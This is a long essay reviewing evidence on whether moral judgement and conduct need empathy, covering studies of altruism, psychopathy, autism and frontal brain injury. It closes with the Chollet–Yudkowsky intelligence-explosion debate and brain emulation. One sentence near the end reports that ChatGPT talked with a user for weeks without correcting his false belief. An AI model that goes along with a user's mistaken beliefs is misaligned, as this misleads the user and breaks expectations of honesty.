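Prinz rejects the claim that moral development needs empathy. Children could also learn which acts are wrong from their parents' anger, from punishment or by imitation. This would explain how people come to condemn acts that cause no visible distress. However, a child who has learned only that hitting brings punishment has little reason to stop when no adult is watching.

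### Elaine and Sheri

The psychologist Daniel Batson tested whether empathy leads people to act for someone else's sake. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), he hypothesizes that empathic concern motivates people to increase the other person's welfare as their ultimate goal. The rival explanation is that people help to stop their own discomfort at seeing someone suffer.

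Themantic Education's *The empathy-altruism hypothesis* describes one of Batson's early experiments, from 1981. Each of 44 women students watched a videotape of an actress, "Elaine", who appeared to receive electric shocks, and was then offered the chance to take her place. Batson and his colleagues told half of the students that Elaine's interests and values were very similar to their own, to increase their concern for her. They also told half of the students that they could leave after watching two of the ten rounds of shocks, while the rest expected to watch all ten. Someone who only wants to escape her own discomfort should leave if leaving is easy.

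| | Share who took Elaine's place when leaving was easy | Share when leaving was hard |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different from them | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar to them | 91% | 82% |

Most of the students with less reason for concern left when they could, while most of those with more reason stayed to help. Each percentage comes from only 11 people, and the similarity may have affected other things besides concern. For example, people may help someone like themselves partly because they feel at one with that person. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, argue that empathic concern produces truly altruistic motivation, and Batson reports that 35 years of experiments strongly support this overall.

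Concern can also lead people to treat others unfairly, as Batson (1995) showed in two further experiments in *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism*. In one, participants listened to an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness who was on a charity's waiting list. They could move her ahead of other children who needed help more or had waited longer. About three-quarters of those told to imagine how she felt did so, compared with about a third of those told to listen objectively. In the other, participants decided which of two people would get a pleasant task and which an unpleasant one. Those who favoured the person they felt for agreed with everyone else that favouring someone was less fair and less moral, so their concern had changed what they did but not how they judged it.

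Bloom uses Sheri's case as evidence against empathy and recommends compassion instead. *The dark side of empathy*, in the Yale Alumni Magazine, quotes him describing compassion as a more distanced concern for others. But Batson measures empathy partly by asking people how compassionate, sympathetic and tender they feel, so the experiment counts against compassion at least as much as against shared feeling. A compassionate person who heard only from Sheri might well make the same mistake, and would need a sense of fairness to avoid it.

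### Judging without feeling for anyone

*Is Empathy Necessary for Morality?* (Prinz, 2013) gives examples of moral judgements that do not seem to depend on empathy. People condemn tax evasion without thinking of anyone who suffers from it, and they condemn the desecration of a grave even if the dead person has no living relatives. A person who has been cheated can judge that she was wronged, but it makes little sense to say that she empathises with herself. Most people think it wrong to kill a healthy man and use his organs to save five patients, although they may well feel more for the five than for him.

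These examples are convincing evidence that people can make a moral judgement without feeling affective empathy at that moment. They are weaker evidence against Hume's view, because a person might first learn to condemn theft by feeling for its victims and later condemn it out of habit. Prinz (2006) still thinks moral judgement is emotional. In his view, judging something wrong means having a sentiment of disapproval towards it, which anger, guilt and disgust supply. He leaves open whether concern is necessary for morality.

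Meghan Masto replies in *Empathy and Its Role in Morality* that people sometimes need empathy to identify the right action and sometimes to motivate themselves to take it. This is plausible for someone deciding whether to tell a friend an unwelcome truth. But her claim makes empathy necessary only in some situations, and in many of those, working out how the other person would feel may be enough.

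Smith himself doubted that fellow feeling is what makes people act well. He imagined a European who learns that an earthquake has killed everyone in China. The man would sleep soundly that night, but he would lie awake if he expected to lose his little finger the next day. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing all those lives to save the finger. Smith concluded that reason and conscience restrain him, because his feeling for strangers is much too weak to do so. Bloom makes a similar argument about public policy. In a New Yorker article quoted by the Center for Building a Culture of Empathy, however, he grants that empathy may be essential in intimate relationships.

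The theologian Stephen Pope asks whether anyone believes that feeling what others feel is absolutely necessary for moral goodness. This is a fair criticism of Bloom for arguing against that view, though Hume and Blair do give shared or aversive feeling a central role.

Research on unusually generous people suggests that empathy and reasoning do not have to compete. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger, 119 effective altruists, who try to give where their money does most good, and 176 members of the public. The donors tended to score high on empathy and the effective altruists on reasoning. Empathy and reasoning each independently predicted more impartial and effective helping. The organ donors also gave away 10.5% of their income, and the effective altruists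 15.5%. The study did not manipulate empathy, so it can't show that empathy made these people generous. But it is evidence against the idea that strong empathy must limit people's help to those close to them.

### Psychopathy and the test of moral rules

People with psychopathy might seem to show what happens to morality without empathy. Forensic psychologists usually assess psychopathy using Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist, rating a person from 0 to 2 on each of 20 items, including lack of empathy, lack of remorse and pathological lying. A common threshold is 30 points out of 40. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose work Hare drew on, compared the condition to colour-blindness because he thought people with it could talk about moral values but not perceive them.

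Blair tested this in 1995 with a task that psychologists had developed for children. The experimenter describes acts that break rules and asks whether each would be acceptable if an authority allowed it. Even three-year-olds usually say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher permitted it, but that hitting another child would still be wrong. An act counts as a moral wrong if it would be wrong even with permission, and as a conventional wrong otherwise. Blair expected people with psychopathy to treat moral wrongs as merely conventional, because they had never learned to associate harm with distress.

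Blair found the opposite error. *Psychopaths and blame* explains that the men in his sample tended to say that no transgression was acceptable, whatever the authority said. They were also less likely to mention a victim's welfare when explaining why an act was wrong. Blair suggested that they could not tell the two kinds of wrong apart and called everything serious to make a good impression. Sackris, in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, notes that Blair tested only ten men, all detained in a treatment facility, and that only six failed to make the distinction. The men had an obvious reason to seem strict about rules, so their answers may not have reflected what they understood.

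Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl removed much of this incentive in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012). They told participants in advance how many of the acts were moral wrongs, so nobody could do well by calling everything a moral wrong. Among 109 imprisoned offenders, the total psychopathy score did not predict performance, but IQ and some parts of the psychopathy score did. Sackris reports that every other attempt to replicate Blair's result has also failed.

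The new version is also flawed, because a person could pass by knowing what other people consider wrong without agreeing. A 2024 review, *Beyond Trolleyology*, describes a study that asked people either whether they found an act acceptable or whether society would. The results suggest that psychopathic traits are associated with different answers to both questions.

Differences in moral judgement between people with more and fewer psychopathic traits are small. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies of 4,376 people and found a correlation of 0.14 between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement. Differences in psychopathy would therefore account for about 2% of the variation in moral judgement. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones, so even 0.14 may be too high. Many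 of the studies also counted willingness to sacrifice one person to save several as unusual, although some moral philosophers think it is correct.

Psychopathic traits may be more closely related to moral choice than to moral judgement. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* gave 102 students ten moral dilemmas and asked both whether an act was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits, particularly those related to a lack of emotion, more often said they would sacrifice someone to save others, but they were no more likely to call it acceptable. This fits the suggestion that people with psychopathy know what is wrong but care less about it. However, the students were predicting their own behaviour in imaginary situations.

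The checklist also counts criminal behaviour, so its connection with bad conduct is partly built into the score. The fact that people with high scores often behave badly is therefore limited evidence that conduct needs empathy even if judgement does not.

A more basic problem is that many of these people may not lack empathy. Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues reviewed 66 studies that had tested the empathy of people assessed with Hare's checklists. According to Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, only 182 of the 1,672 results (11%) were statistically significant. About 5% would be significant by chance if there were no real differences. If small samples had hidden real differences, the share should have been higher in the larger studies, but it was not.

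Counting significant results does not measure how large a difference is. Many of the tests also asked people to name the emotion in a photograph of a face, which measures cognitive empathy, whereas theories of psychopathy mostly concern affective empathy. There is some evidence of a difference in affective empathy. In 1997 Blair and his colleagues found that 18 men with psychopathy sweated less than other prisoners when shown pictures of crying faces, but not when shown pictures of threats such as a snake. Aftermath's *Psychopathy, pain tolerance, and empathy for others in pain* (2026) summarises a review that links psychopathic traits in the general population to weaker brain responses to other people's pain.

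Psychopathy is therefore a poor test of whether moral judgement requires empathy. If people with high psychopathy scores have normal empathy, their normal judgement doesn't show whether judgement requires it. If some of them have reduced affective empathy, as the 1997 experiment suggests, their judgement is evidence that adults can tell right from wrong without much of it, but they may have had enough as children to learn the difference.

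Evidence about younger people is inconsistent. An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology reports that juvenile offenders with psychopathic traits differed from others across a wider range of moral reasoning than adults with such traits do. Perhaps their reasoning matures late, or the adults have learned to give acceptable answers. But in the only two adolescent samples in Marshall and colleagues' analysis, those with more psychopathic traits tended to make more typical moral judgements.

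### Autism and the concern to do right

Many autistic people find it hard to read what non-autistic people think or feel. In *Autism, empathy and moral agency* (2002), the philosopher Kennett used this to argue against Hume's view that empathy is the basis of morality. If Hume were right, autistic people should be as indifferent to morality as people with psychopathy supposedly are. Kennett instead described some autistic people as "conscientious, though often clumsy, moral agents" (quoted in *Psychopathy, Mindreading, and Moral Responsibility*, 2010).

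Kennett's examples included autistic adults who had worked out by explicit reasoning how to treat other people, because they could not rely on intuition. She argued that they were moved by a concern to act for good reasons, which is much closer to Kant's account of morality than to Hume's.

Her argument works against the claim that moral agents need good cognitive empathy, but it is much weaker against Hume, whose sympathy is a shared feeling. Simply Psychology's *Relationship Between Psychopathy And Autism*, which summarises a systematic review, reports that autistic people often have intact or heightened affective empathy. An autistic woman who fails to notice that a colleague is upset may be very distressed when she finds out. If so, feeling for others could make her conscientious, and she may work out what they need by reasoning.

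Blair's research on autistic children supports this reading. In 1996 he gave them the task about moral and conventional rules, and even those who failed false-belief tests made the distinction. In 1999 he found that autistic children, like other children, sweated more when they saw pictures of people in distress than when they saw neutral pictures. These results fit his theory that children learn about harm by reacting to distress, without having to understand what the victim believes.

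Some moral judgements require understanding what a person believed. If a woman puts poison in her friend's coffee because she thinks it is sugar, most people blame her less than if she had meant to kill him. In 2011 Joseph Moran and colleagues gave stories like this to 13 autistic and 13 non-autistic adults. The autistic adults had passed ordinary false-belief tests, but they put less weight on whether the harm was an accident. The study was small, and it does not show that autistic people care less about harm, since the autistic adults judged accidental harm more severely, if anything.

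Some philosophers have gone much further. Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020), written from an autistic person's point of view, criticises Deborah Barnbaum for excluding autistic people from the moral community altogether. Kennett's examples of conscientious autistic people are enough to refute that view, whatever explains their conduct.

In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued that autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other, but that usually only the autistic person is diagnosed with poor empathy. He called this the "double empathy problem". A test that uses non-autistic faces and conversations may therefore measure familiarity with non-autistic people as well as a general ability to understand others.

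In 2020, Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested how well autistic and non-autistic people share information by having them pass a story along a chain. Chains of autistic people kept as many details as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more. In a larger study of 311 people, published in 2025, mixed chains did as well as the others. The newer result casts doubt on the idea that mixed groups must communicate badly, but in both studies autistic people passed information to each other as well as non-autistic people did. Retelling a story is a narrow test that does not show whether people understand each other's feelings.

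### What each claim still supports

A person can judge that an act is wrong without sharing someone's feeling, so moral judgement does not need empathy in that sense. Prinz's examples show this without clinical evidence. Cognitive empathy is harder to do without, because blame often depends on what people knew and intended. A mind with poor cognitive empathy could know that poisoning is wrong and still blame the wrong person for it. It could reduce such mistakes by asking people what they had believed, if they answered honestly.

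The claim that moral conduct needs empathy is strongest for empathic concern. Batson's experiments are good evidence that concern leads people to make some sacrifice to help others, and nothing similar shows that sharing a feeling is necessary. But other motives could probably have the same effect. Kennett's examples suggest that some people act from a desire to do what is right, and Batson's participants who treated Sheri fairly must have given weight to fairness. Sackris doubts that moral motivation could fail while other motivation stays intact, because people with weak emotions should also have trouble choosing what to eat. That prediction is relevant to patients with frontal-lobe damage, some of whom struggle with ordinary decisions.

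Someone with no concern for others and no wish to do right could still keep promises to maintain a good reputation. But they would have no reason to keep a promise that nobody else could check, so reputation alone is a poor basis for reliability. This is one reason some researchers propose building empathy into machines.

It remains plausible that human children need affective empathy to develop morally, but nobody has tested this properly. That would require following children who had little affective empathy from the start but otherwise normal emotions and care. If Hoffman and Blair are right, a child also needs to be around people whose distress he can see, so a child who grew up alone would not learn morality this way even if his capacity for empathy were intact. Their theories describe a causal route to morality, and Kennett's cases suggest that explicit reasoning can at least partly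 replace it.

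## Brain injury, emotion and practical judgement

Some patients with frontal lobe damage score normally on intelligence tests but ruin their careers and marriages. The neurologist Antonio Damasio concluded from such cases that people cannot make sound practical decisions without emotion. These patients live among other people but lack empathy, or perhaps most emotion.

### Phineas Gage

On 13 September 1848, Phineas Gage, a 25-year-old railway foreman in Vermont, was packing gunpowder into a hole in a rock when it exploded. The blast drove his tamping iron, a rod more than three and a half feet long, in under his left cheekbone and out through the top of his head. He survived, but his friends said he was "no longer Gage", and his employers would not give him his old job back. His doctor, John Harlow, wrote that their most efficient foreman had become fitful, profane, obstinate and unable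 to keep to a plan.

Macmillan (2008) points out in *Phineas Gage* that Harlow described the change in Gage in fewer than 200 words, and that almost everything known about it comes from this passage. Harlow published it in 1868, eight years after Gage's death. Henry Bigelow of Harvard, the only other doctor to examine Gage and publish his findings, portrayed him as fully recovered. *Neuroscience Education Begins With Good Science* (2022) suggests that each man's view on whether different parts of the brain have different functions may have influenced what he reported.

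Gage held steady jobs for years after his injury, though later writers turned him into a drunken, violent drifter and *Phineas Gage's great legacy* (2020) says he "could no longer hold a steady job". He worked at a stable in New Hampshire for about 18 months and then drove stagecoaches in Chile for about seven years. According to Macmillan's page *Psychosocial Adaptation*, published by the University of Akron, the Chilean job probably required him to be ready at four in the morning, load the luggage, collect the fares and drive a team of horses 110 miles in 13 hours. A doctor who knew him there reported "no impairment whatever of his mental faculties". Gage began to drift from job to job only in the last months of his life, after he developed epilepsy.

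Macmillan suspects that the fixed routine helped Gage relearn how to behave. He compares Gage with a woman who had severe frontal damage from the age of 17 and behaved without inhibition for ten years. She then moved in with a man who wrote out her daily tasks in a fixed order, and after two years she could look after herself and do the shopping. If Macmillan is right, Gage's case suggests that external structure can make up for some loss of judgement.

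The records of Gage's case are too incomplete to prove that moral judgement requires particular brain systems, although *The neurobiology of moral sense* (2013) presents him as unequivocal proof. Nobody tested his moral judgement, and nobody knows exactly what damage he had. A 1994 reconstruction placed the damage on both sides of the brain, but a better one from 2004, based on detailed scans of his skull, placed it on the left.

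### Elliot

The evidence about Damasio's patient Elliot, also known as EVR, is much better. Elliot was a responsible man with a good job until, at 35, he had surgery for a brain tumour. He was left with damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, recount that he lost his job because he was unreliable, he went bankrupt in an ill-advised business and his marriage ended. He eventually had to move in with his parents. Yet his scores for intelligence, language and attention were normal or better.

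He also struggled with small decisions. To choose a restaurant, he would compare the menus and seating plans, drive past each place to see how busy it was, and still be unable to decide. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio describes showing him pictures of burning houses and drowning people. Elliot said that such things had once moved him but no longer did. In laboratory tests, he reasoned normally about moral dilemmas, and he could think of many ways to handle an awkward social situation and predict their consequences, but after one session he remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do.

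Elliot's case is convincing evidence that a person can know what is sensible and right and still be unable to run his own life. It is less clear that his lack of feeling was the cause, because the same injury could have impaired his emotions and his decision-making separately.

### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio proposed that emotion normally guides decisions through what he called somatic markers, meaning bodily ones.

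1. When something goes well or badly, the body responds, for instance with a racing heart or a tight stomach. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex links that kind of situation with that response.
2. When the person later considers an option that might turn out the same way, this region triggers the response again. Sometimes the brain only acts as if the body had responded.
3. The option then feels good or bad, though the person may not know why.
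4. This feeling eliminates some options immediately, and the person can reason about the few that remain.
5. After damage to this region, an actual loss can still cause an emotion, but the thought of a future loss does not. The person may then deliberate endlessly or choose whatever is attractive now.

Damasio describes a patient who drove to the laboratory on an icy road and stayed calm when other drivers panicked and skidded. The next day, he spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against two dates for his next appointment. When the researchers told him to come on the second date, he agreed at once.

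None of the five steps involves empathy. The feeling that stops a man from making a bad investment concerns his own money, and he would need such feelings even if he lived alone. So if Damasio is right, practical competence depends on emotion but might not depend on feeling anything for other people.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio's colleague Antoine Bechara designed a card game to test the hypothesis. Players choose 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Every card wins money, but some also carry a loss. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* (2022) sets out the payoffs for the first ten cards in each deck:

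| Deck | Gain on each card | Losses in ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players gradually move to C and D, while patients with ventromedial damage keep choosing from A and B. In 1997 Bechara and his colleagues compared ten healthy players with six patients and measured how much they sweated. The healthy players began to sweat more when they were about to choose from a bad deck, even before they could say anything was wrong with it. *Working Memory in the Processing of the Iowa Gambling Task* puts their first hunches at around the fiftieth card. The patients never showed this response. Three of them eventually worked out which decks were bad but went on choosing from them, much as Elliot could describe a sensible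 plan without following it.

Other researchers doubted that the healthy players were relying on unconscious feelings. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players in more detail and found that those who chose well could usually say which decks were better. Players who know this may not need a bodily signal to choose well. The sweating may also be a response to the higher stakes in the bad decks. When Ian Tomb and colleagues changed the payoffs so that the good decks had the higher stakes, players sweated more before choosing from those decks, and still chose them.

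Another possible explanation for the patients' mistakes is that they had trouble with reversal learning, which was also difficult for calves that grew up alone. Decks A and B look better at first, because their gains are larger and the heavy losses come later, so a player has to form a preference and then give it up. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, and patients with ventromedial damage then did as well as healthy people. This result is hard to explain if the patients simply cannot feel the threat of a future loss.

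The game does detect a real weakness. Schneider and Koenigs cite a study of 344 patients in which poor play was most strongly linked to ventromedial damage. But they note that the somatic marker hypothesis does not explain why patients with this damage often produce false memories, or why many become more irritable.

### Injury in infancy

In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues, including Damasio, described two young adults who had suffered frontal brain damage before they were 16 months old. One was a woman who had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months, and the other was a man who had had surgery for a tumour at three months. Both had normal intelligence and had grown up in stable homes with devoted parents and well-adjusted siblings.

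The woman stole from her family, lied constantly, attacked people and was dangerously insensitive to her baby's needs. The man ran up debts, committed petty thefts, sometimes assaulted people and neglected his child. Neither showed any remorse. Greene and Haidt (2002) contrast them with patients like Elliot, who are more likely to hurt themselves than other people.

The two also responded to moral dilemmas mostly in terms of avoiding punishment, as ten-year-olds typically do, whereas Elliot's answers had been normal for an adult. Schneider and Koenigs describe a similar result from a 2014 study, in which patients with early damage were more willing than those with adult damage to approve of violent acts that benefited only the person who committed them.

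These findings suggest that emotion matters most while a person is learning morality. An adult who loses much of his emotion can still rely on the morality he has already learned, but a child with abnormal emotional responses may never learn it. Hoffman's and Blair's theories of how children learn from other people's distress would predict this. The two patients also show that a child with attentive parents can still fail to learn morality.

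However, the patients had other problems that could have interfered with moral learning. Both failed a puzzle that requires planning, and the woman was poor at discovering a rule from feedback about her mistakes. Early damage may also affect more of the brain. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* suggests that distant areas may need normal connections with this region to develop properly.

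Another patient, JP, complicates the comparison between early and late injury. He was born in Kentucky in 1912 with massive damage to both frontal lobes, probably from the instruments used at his birth. His IQ was 97. He repeatedly stole cars, drove them in whatever direction they were facing until the fuel ran out, and then telephoned his parents. Once he took a young woman out to dinner, stole her purse while she was in the restroom and went to Alabama. Yet Benjamin, Schildkrout and colleagues (2022) report in *Life-long deficits in social adaptation and the frontal lobes* that he could say what people generally consider right and wrong. They think he may have learned this by rote, and that he could not apply it to himself. So early damage does not always prevent someone from learning moral rules, although it may keep those rules from having much influence on their behaviour.

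### Sacrificing one person to save others

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, tested whether emotion affects moral judgement in adults. They gave 50 imaginary situations to six patients with ventromedial damage, 12 patients with damage elsewhere and 12 healthy people. The six patients had IQs from 84 to 143, and a neuropsychologist rated empathy as severely impaired in five of them and moderately impaired in the sixth.

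The patients answered normally when the situation had no moral element, and when the harm was indirect, such as diverting a runaway boxcar towards one person to save five. Their answers differed in 13 situations where someone could save several people only by doing something horrible, such as smothering a baby. The odds that a patient would accept the act were 4.7 times those for a healthy person, so if a healthy person had a 20% chance of accepting it, a patient would have a 54% chance. But all six patients refused when the act was purely selfish, such as abandoning a baby to avoid caring for it.

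Koenigs and colleagues concluded that emotion is necessary for normal judgement in a limited set of dilemmas. Their patients still knew that harming people is wrong and that saving more lives is better. When those principles conflicted, the patients may have felt less of the horror that leads other people to refuse to harm someone to save more lives. By contrast, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with damage to the hippocampus had stronger emotional reactions and accepted such harm less often than healthy people.

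As in the studies of psychopathy, an unusual answer is not necessarily a mistake. The patients were also asked "Would you…?", so they may have been predicting what they would do rather than judging whether it was right. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that nobody knows what they would do in a real emergency.

When another player in a money game offers such patients an unfair share, they are more likely than other people to reject it, even though they then get nothing. Koenigs and colleagues attribute this to poorly controlled anger. Schneider and Koenigs also report that patients share less with anonymous partners and repay less to partners who have trusted them. These games are closer to everyday moral conduct than the dilemmas are.

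### Empathy or emotion in general

Koenigs's six patients had lost much of their guilt and embarrassment as well as their empathy, so we can't tell from the study which loss changed their answers. Ventromedial damage may not even mainly reduce affective empathy. In a 2009 study by Simone Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues, patients with this damage reported taking other people's points of view less often than healthy people did, but they caught other people's emotions as easily. Patients with damage to a different frontal area showed the opposite pattern. Attention may explain some of the difficulty, since patients with ventromedial damage look less at the eyes when reading a face and do better when someone tells them to look there.

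Most of the older studies had fewer than ten patients. Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (*Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, 2024) tested 25 patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage, 15 with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. Participants could rest for a small reward or squeeze a handle hard for a larger one. In half of the trials the money went to a stranger. The patients with ventromedial damage earned about as much for themselves as the others did, but about a quarter less for the stranger. A general lack of motivation cannot easily explain that difference. The task measured willingness to make an effort for someone else, which is part of empathic concern, but not what the patients felt.

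The exact location of the damage also mattered. Patients with damage nearer the midline worked less for the stranger, while those with damage further to the side worked relatively more. Older studies that treated the region as a single area may therefore have combined patients with opposite changes.

In *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* (Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues, 2025), 28 patients had to learn which of two symbols was more likely to win points. Compared with both control groups, they were less accurate when the points earned money for a stranger than when the points were worth nothing to anyone. Yet they rated their own empathy about as highly as the other participants did on a questionnaire. They may have had normal empathy but been worse at learning how to act on it. But patients with this damage often lack insight into their own difficulties,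 so their families' ratings would be a useful check.

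## Whether findings about humans apply to emulated and artificial minds

The patients, prisoners and orphans described so far all had human brains, and in 2017 two AI researchers publicly disagreed about whether the findings about them apply to other kinds of mind. François Chollet's essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" argued that an AI could not rapidly make itself vastly more intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered him almost paragraph by paragraph in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

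### Chollet's argument from feral children

Chollet's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Children who grow up outside human culture do not develop human intelligence. If they live in the wild from their earliest years, they cannot acquire language after they return.
2. So a human brain does not produce intelligence by itself. It also needs a body, an upbringing and a culture.
3. The same is true of any mind, because intelligence is always part of a larger system.
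4. So nobody can make an AI arbitrarily intelligent just by improving its "brain".

Chollet believes newborn brains come with built-in assumptions about having hands that grab and a mouth that sucks. He asks whether a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days.

Step 1 is overstated, since Victor and Genie both learned words after their rescue and the Czech twins reached nearly normal intelligence. But Chollet could instead claim only that such children develop much less than others. The main difficulty is step 3, because evidence about human children cannot establish it.

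### Why brains rely on light

Yudkowsky replied by comparing company to light. The visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes, does not develop properly without something to see. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one eye shut in several kittens for the first few months of life. When they opened the eye, very few cells in the visual cortex responded to it, and the kittens were almost blind in that eye. Closing an adult cat's eye for months did not cause this damage.

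This is the standard example of experience-expectant development, a term William Greenough and his colleagues introduced in 1987. Genes produce a rough version of the wiring, with more connections than the animal will keep, and ordinary experience determines which ones survive. This works because kittens normally have things to look at. Greenough contrasted experience-expectant development with experience-dependent development, in which the brain stores what a particular individual learns, such as the layout of a neighbourhood.

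Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on the details of vision.

1. If something is always present in a species' environment, genes that assume its presence do no harm, so the species tends to acquire them.
2. Light was always present, and the visual cortex came to need it.
3. If one child in ten had grown up in total darkness and first seen light as an adult, humans would probably have evolved a visual cortex that could develop without it. For example, the retina could have sent the brain made-up shapes.
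4. Human children have always had other people around them, so their brains could come to rely on company in the same way.
5. The fact that children need company therefore doesn't show that intelligence needs it.

Evidence from animal development makes the idea in step 3 more plausible. In many mammals, waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before the eyes open and help to organise its connections with the brain.

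This argument is a good answer to the claim that every mind must be like a human one, because it explains why isolated children do badly without implying anything about minds with a different history. Yudkowsky adds that even if evolution never produced a mind that could do without company, an engineer might, just as people build cars although no animal has wheels.

### Where an isolated mind would get its knowledge

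The comparison with light works less well for what children learn from other people. Made-up shapes could prepare a brain to see because edges and movement look much the same everywhere, but no such simple signal could teach algebra or which mushrooms are poisonous. Company helps a child's brain develop, and through it the child also learns what earlier people worked out. Yudkowsky's argument is a reason to think a differently built mind might develop without company, but it leaves open where that mind would get this knowledge.

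One of his own examples supports Chollet. In it, a person in 1517 sees the design of an air conditioner but does not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. People in 1517 had much the same brains as people today, but they lacked five centuries of other people's discoveries.

Yudkowsky's answer is that a mind can learn directly from the world, and that some minds learn more from it than others. He illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the probability that the next toss will be heads as

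(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives heads a probability of 151/227, or about two-thirds. The rule can learn any fixed bias without a teacher. But if the coin alternates perfectly between heads and tails, the rule keeps giving a probability of about one half, while a person soon sees the pattern. A mind that could recognise more kinds of pattern than humans can might likewise discover things that people need generations to find.

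Chollet cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method of solving problems does better than chance when averaged over every possible problem. Yudkowsky replies that the real world is orderly, so a method can be very general in practice without working in every imaginable universe. He seems right about this, but it doesn't settle how much one mind could discover in a reasonable time, since experiments in chemistry or medicine can take years. Yudkowsky accepts that a mind needs some experience, and correctly points out that "some" might mean three days rather than three decades, though this is a possibility rather than an estimate.

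He also notes that human civilization developed without learning from aliens, and that the program AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without studying human games. But civilization consisted of billions of people who exchanged what they learned, so it is a poor model for a solitary mind. His example of Garry Kasparov has a similar weakness. Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online, which suggests that people often combine their thinking badly, but he had already learned from generations of other players.

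Yudkowsky and Chollet disagree less than it first appears about whether a mind needs other minds. Yudkowsky expects an advanced AI to learn from the internet, so it would not be culturally isolated. In *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) agrees with Chollet that the most influential people rarely owed their influence to intelligence alone. But he expects that simulating a large population of average humans at high speed would accelerate science. The simulated people would also have each other for company.

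### What a copied brain would inherit

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes how engineers might make an emulated mind by scanning a brain in fine detail, building a software model of its parts and their connections, and running the model on a computer. Nobody has done this with a human brain. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, fewer than 500 people worldwide work on brain emulation.

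Yudkowsky's argument about light has the opposite implication for such a mind. If human brains evolved to rely on company, a faithful copy of one should rely on it too. This could happen without the engineers knowing about it, because they can copy the parts of a brain without understanding the whole.

The emulation's needs would also depend on whose brain the engineers copied. An emulated adult would keep most of the original person's memories and skills, along with the effects of a normal childhood, so studies of isolated adults would be a better guide to its future than Genie's case. An emulated newborn would still need someone to bring it up.

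Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation could run briefly without much of a body or surroundings, but that a human one would need a body and communication to keep working for long. They cite an experiment by Zubek in which people deprived of sensation or movement developed intellectual and perceptual problems within days, but Zubek's later work traced nearly all the loss of thinking ability to monotony rather than solitude. His findings are good evidence that an emulation would need things to see and do, but much weaker evidence that it would need company to think clearly.

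In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson predicts that an emulation with no connection to the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide. He thinks an emulation with even crude eyes or ears and fingers might find life worth living and do useful work such as mathematics or writing novels. He gives no experimental evidence, but his view is consistent with Zubek's results.

Simulating surroundings for an emulated mind should be fairly easy. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an adequate environment, which lets the emulation act and respond, from a convincing one, which it could hardly tell from reality. They think a person might adapt to an adequate environment but find it confining. They estimate that a convincing one would take several hundred trillion calculations per second, a tiny fraction of what emulating the brain would need.

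### Simulated and copied companions

Providing an emulated person with company would take more computing power than providing scenery, because a second emulated person would need as much as the first. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson judges that intelligent simulated characters would usually cost too much. But he assumed that emulations would arrive when other AI was less than halfway to human ability. Language models have made that assumption doubtful, and they could already provide an emulation with cheap conversation.

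Such conversation might do some good. Isolated old people in Dodge's trial benefited from talking by video, so a companion does not have to be in the same room. But ChatGPT talked with Allan Brooks for weeks without correcting his false belief. A simulated friend could likewise relieve an emulation's loneliness but fail to correct its mistakes.

An emulation could also have copies of itself for company. Hanson expects whole teams to be copied together and to socialise mostly among themselves, and he predicts that copies of one person would trust each other more than relatives do. In *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014), he also predicts that emulations would base their identity more on their team than on their individual personality. These are forecasts from economics and other social theory rather than findings about minds, but a team of different people would give an emulation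 fairly ordinary company.

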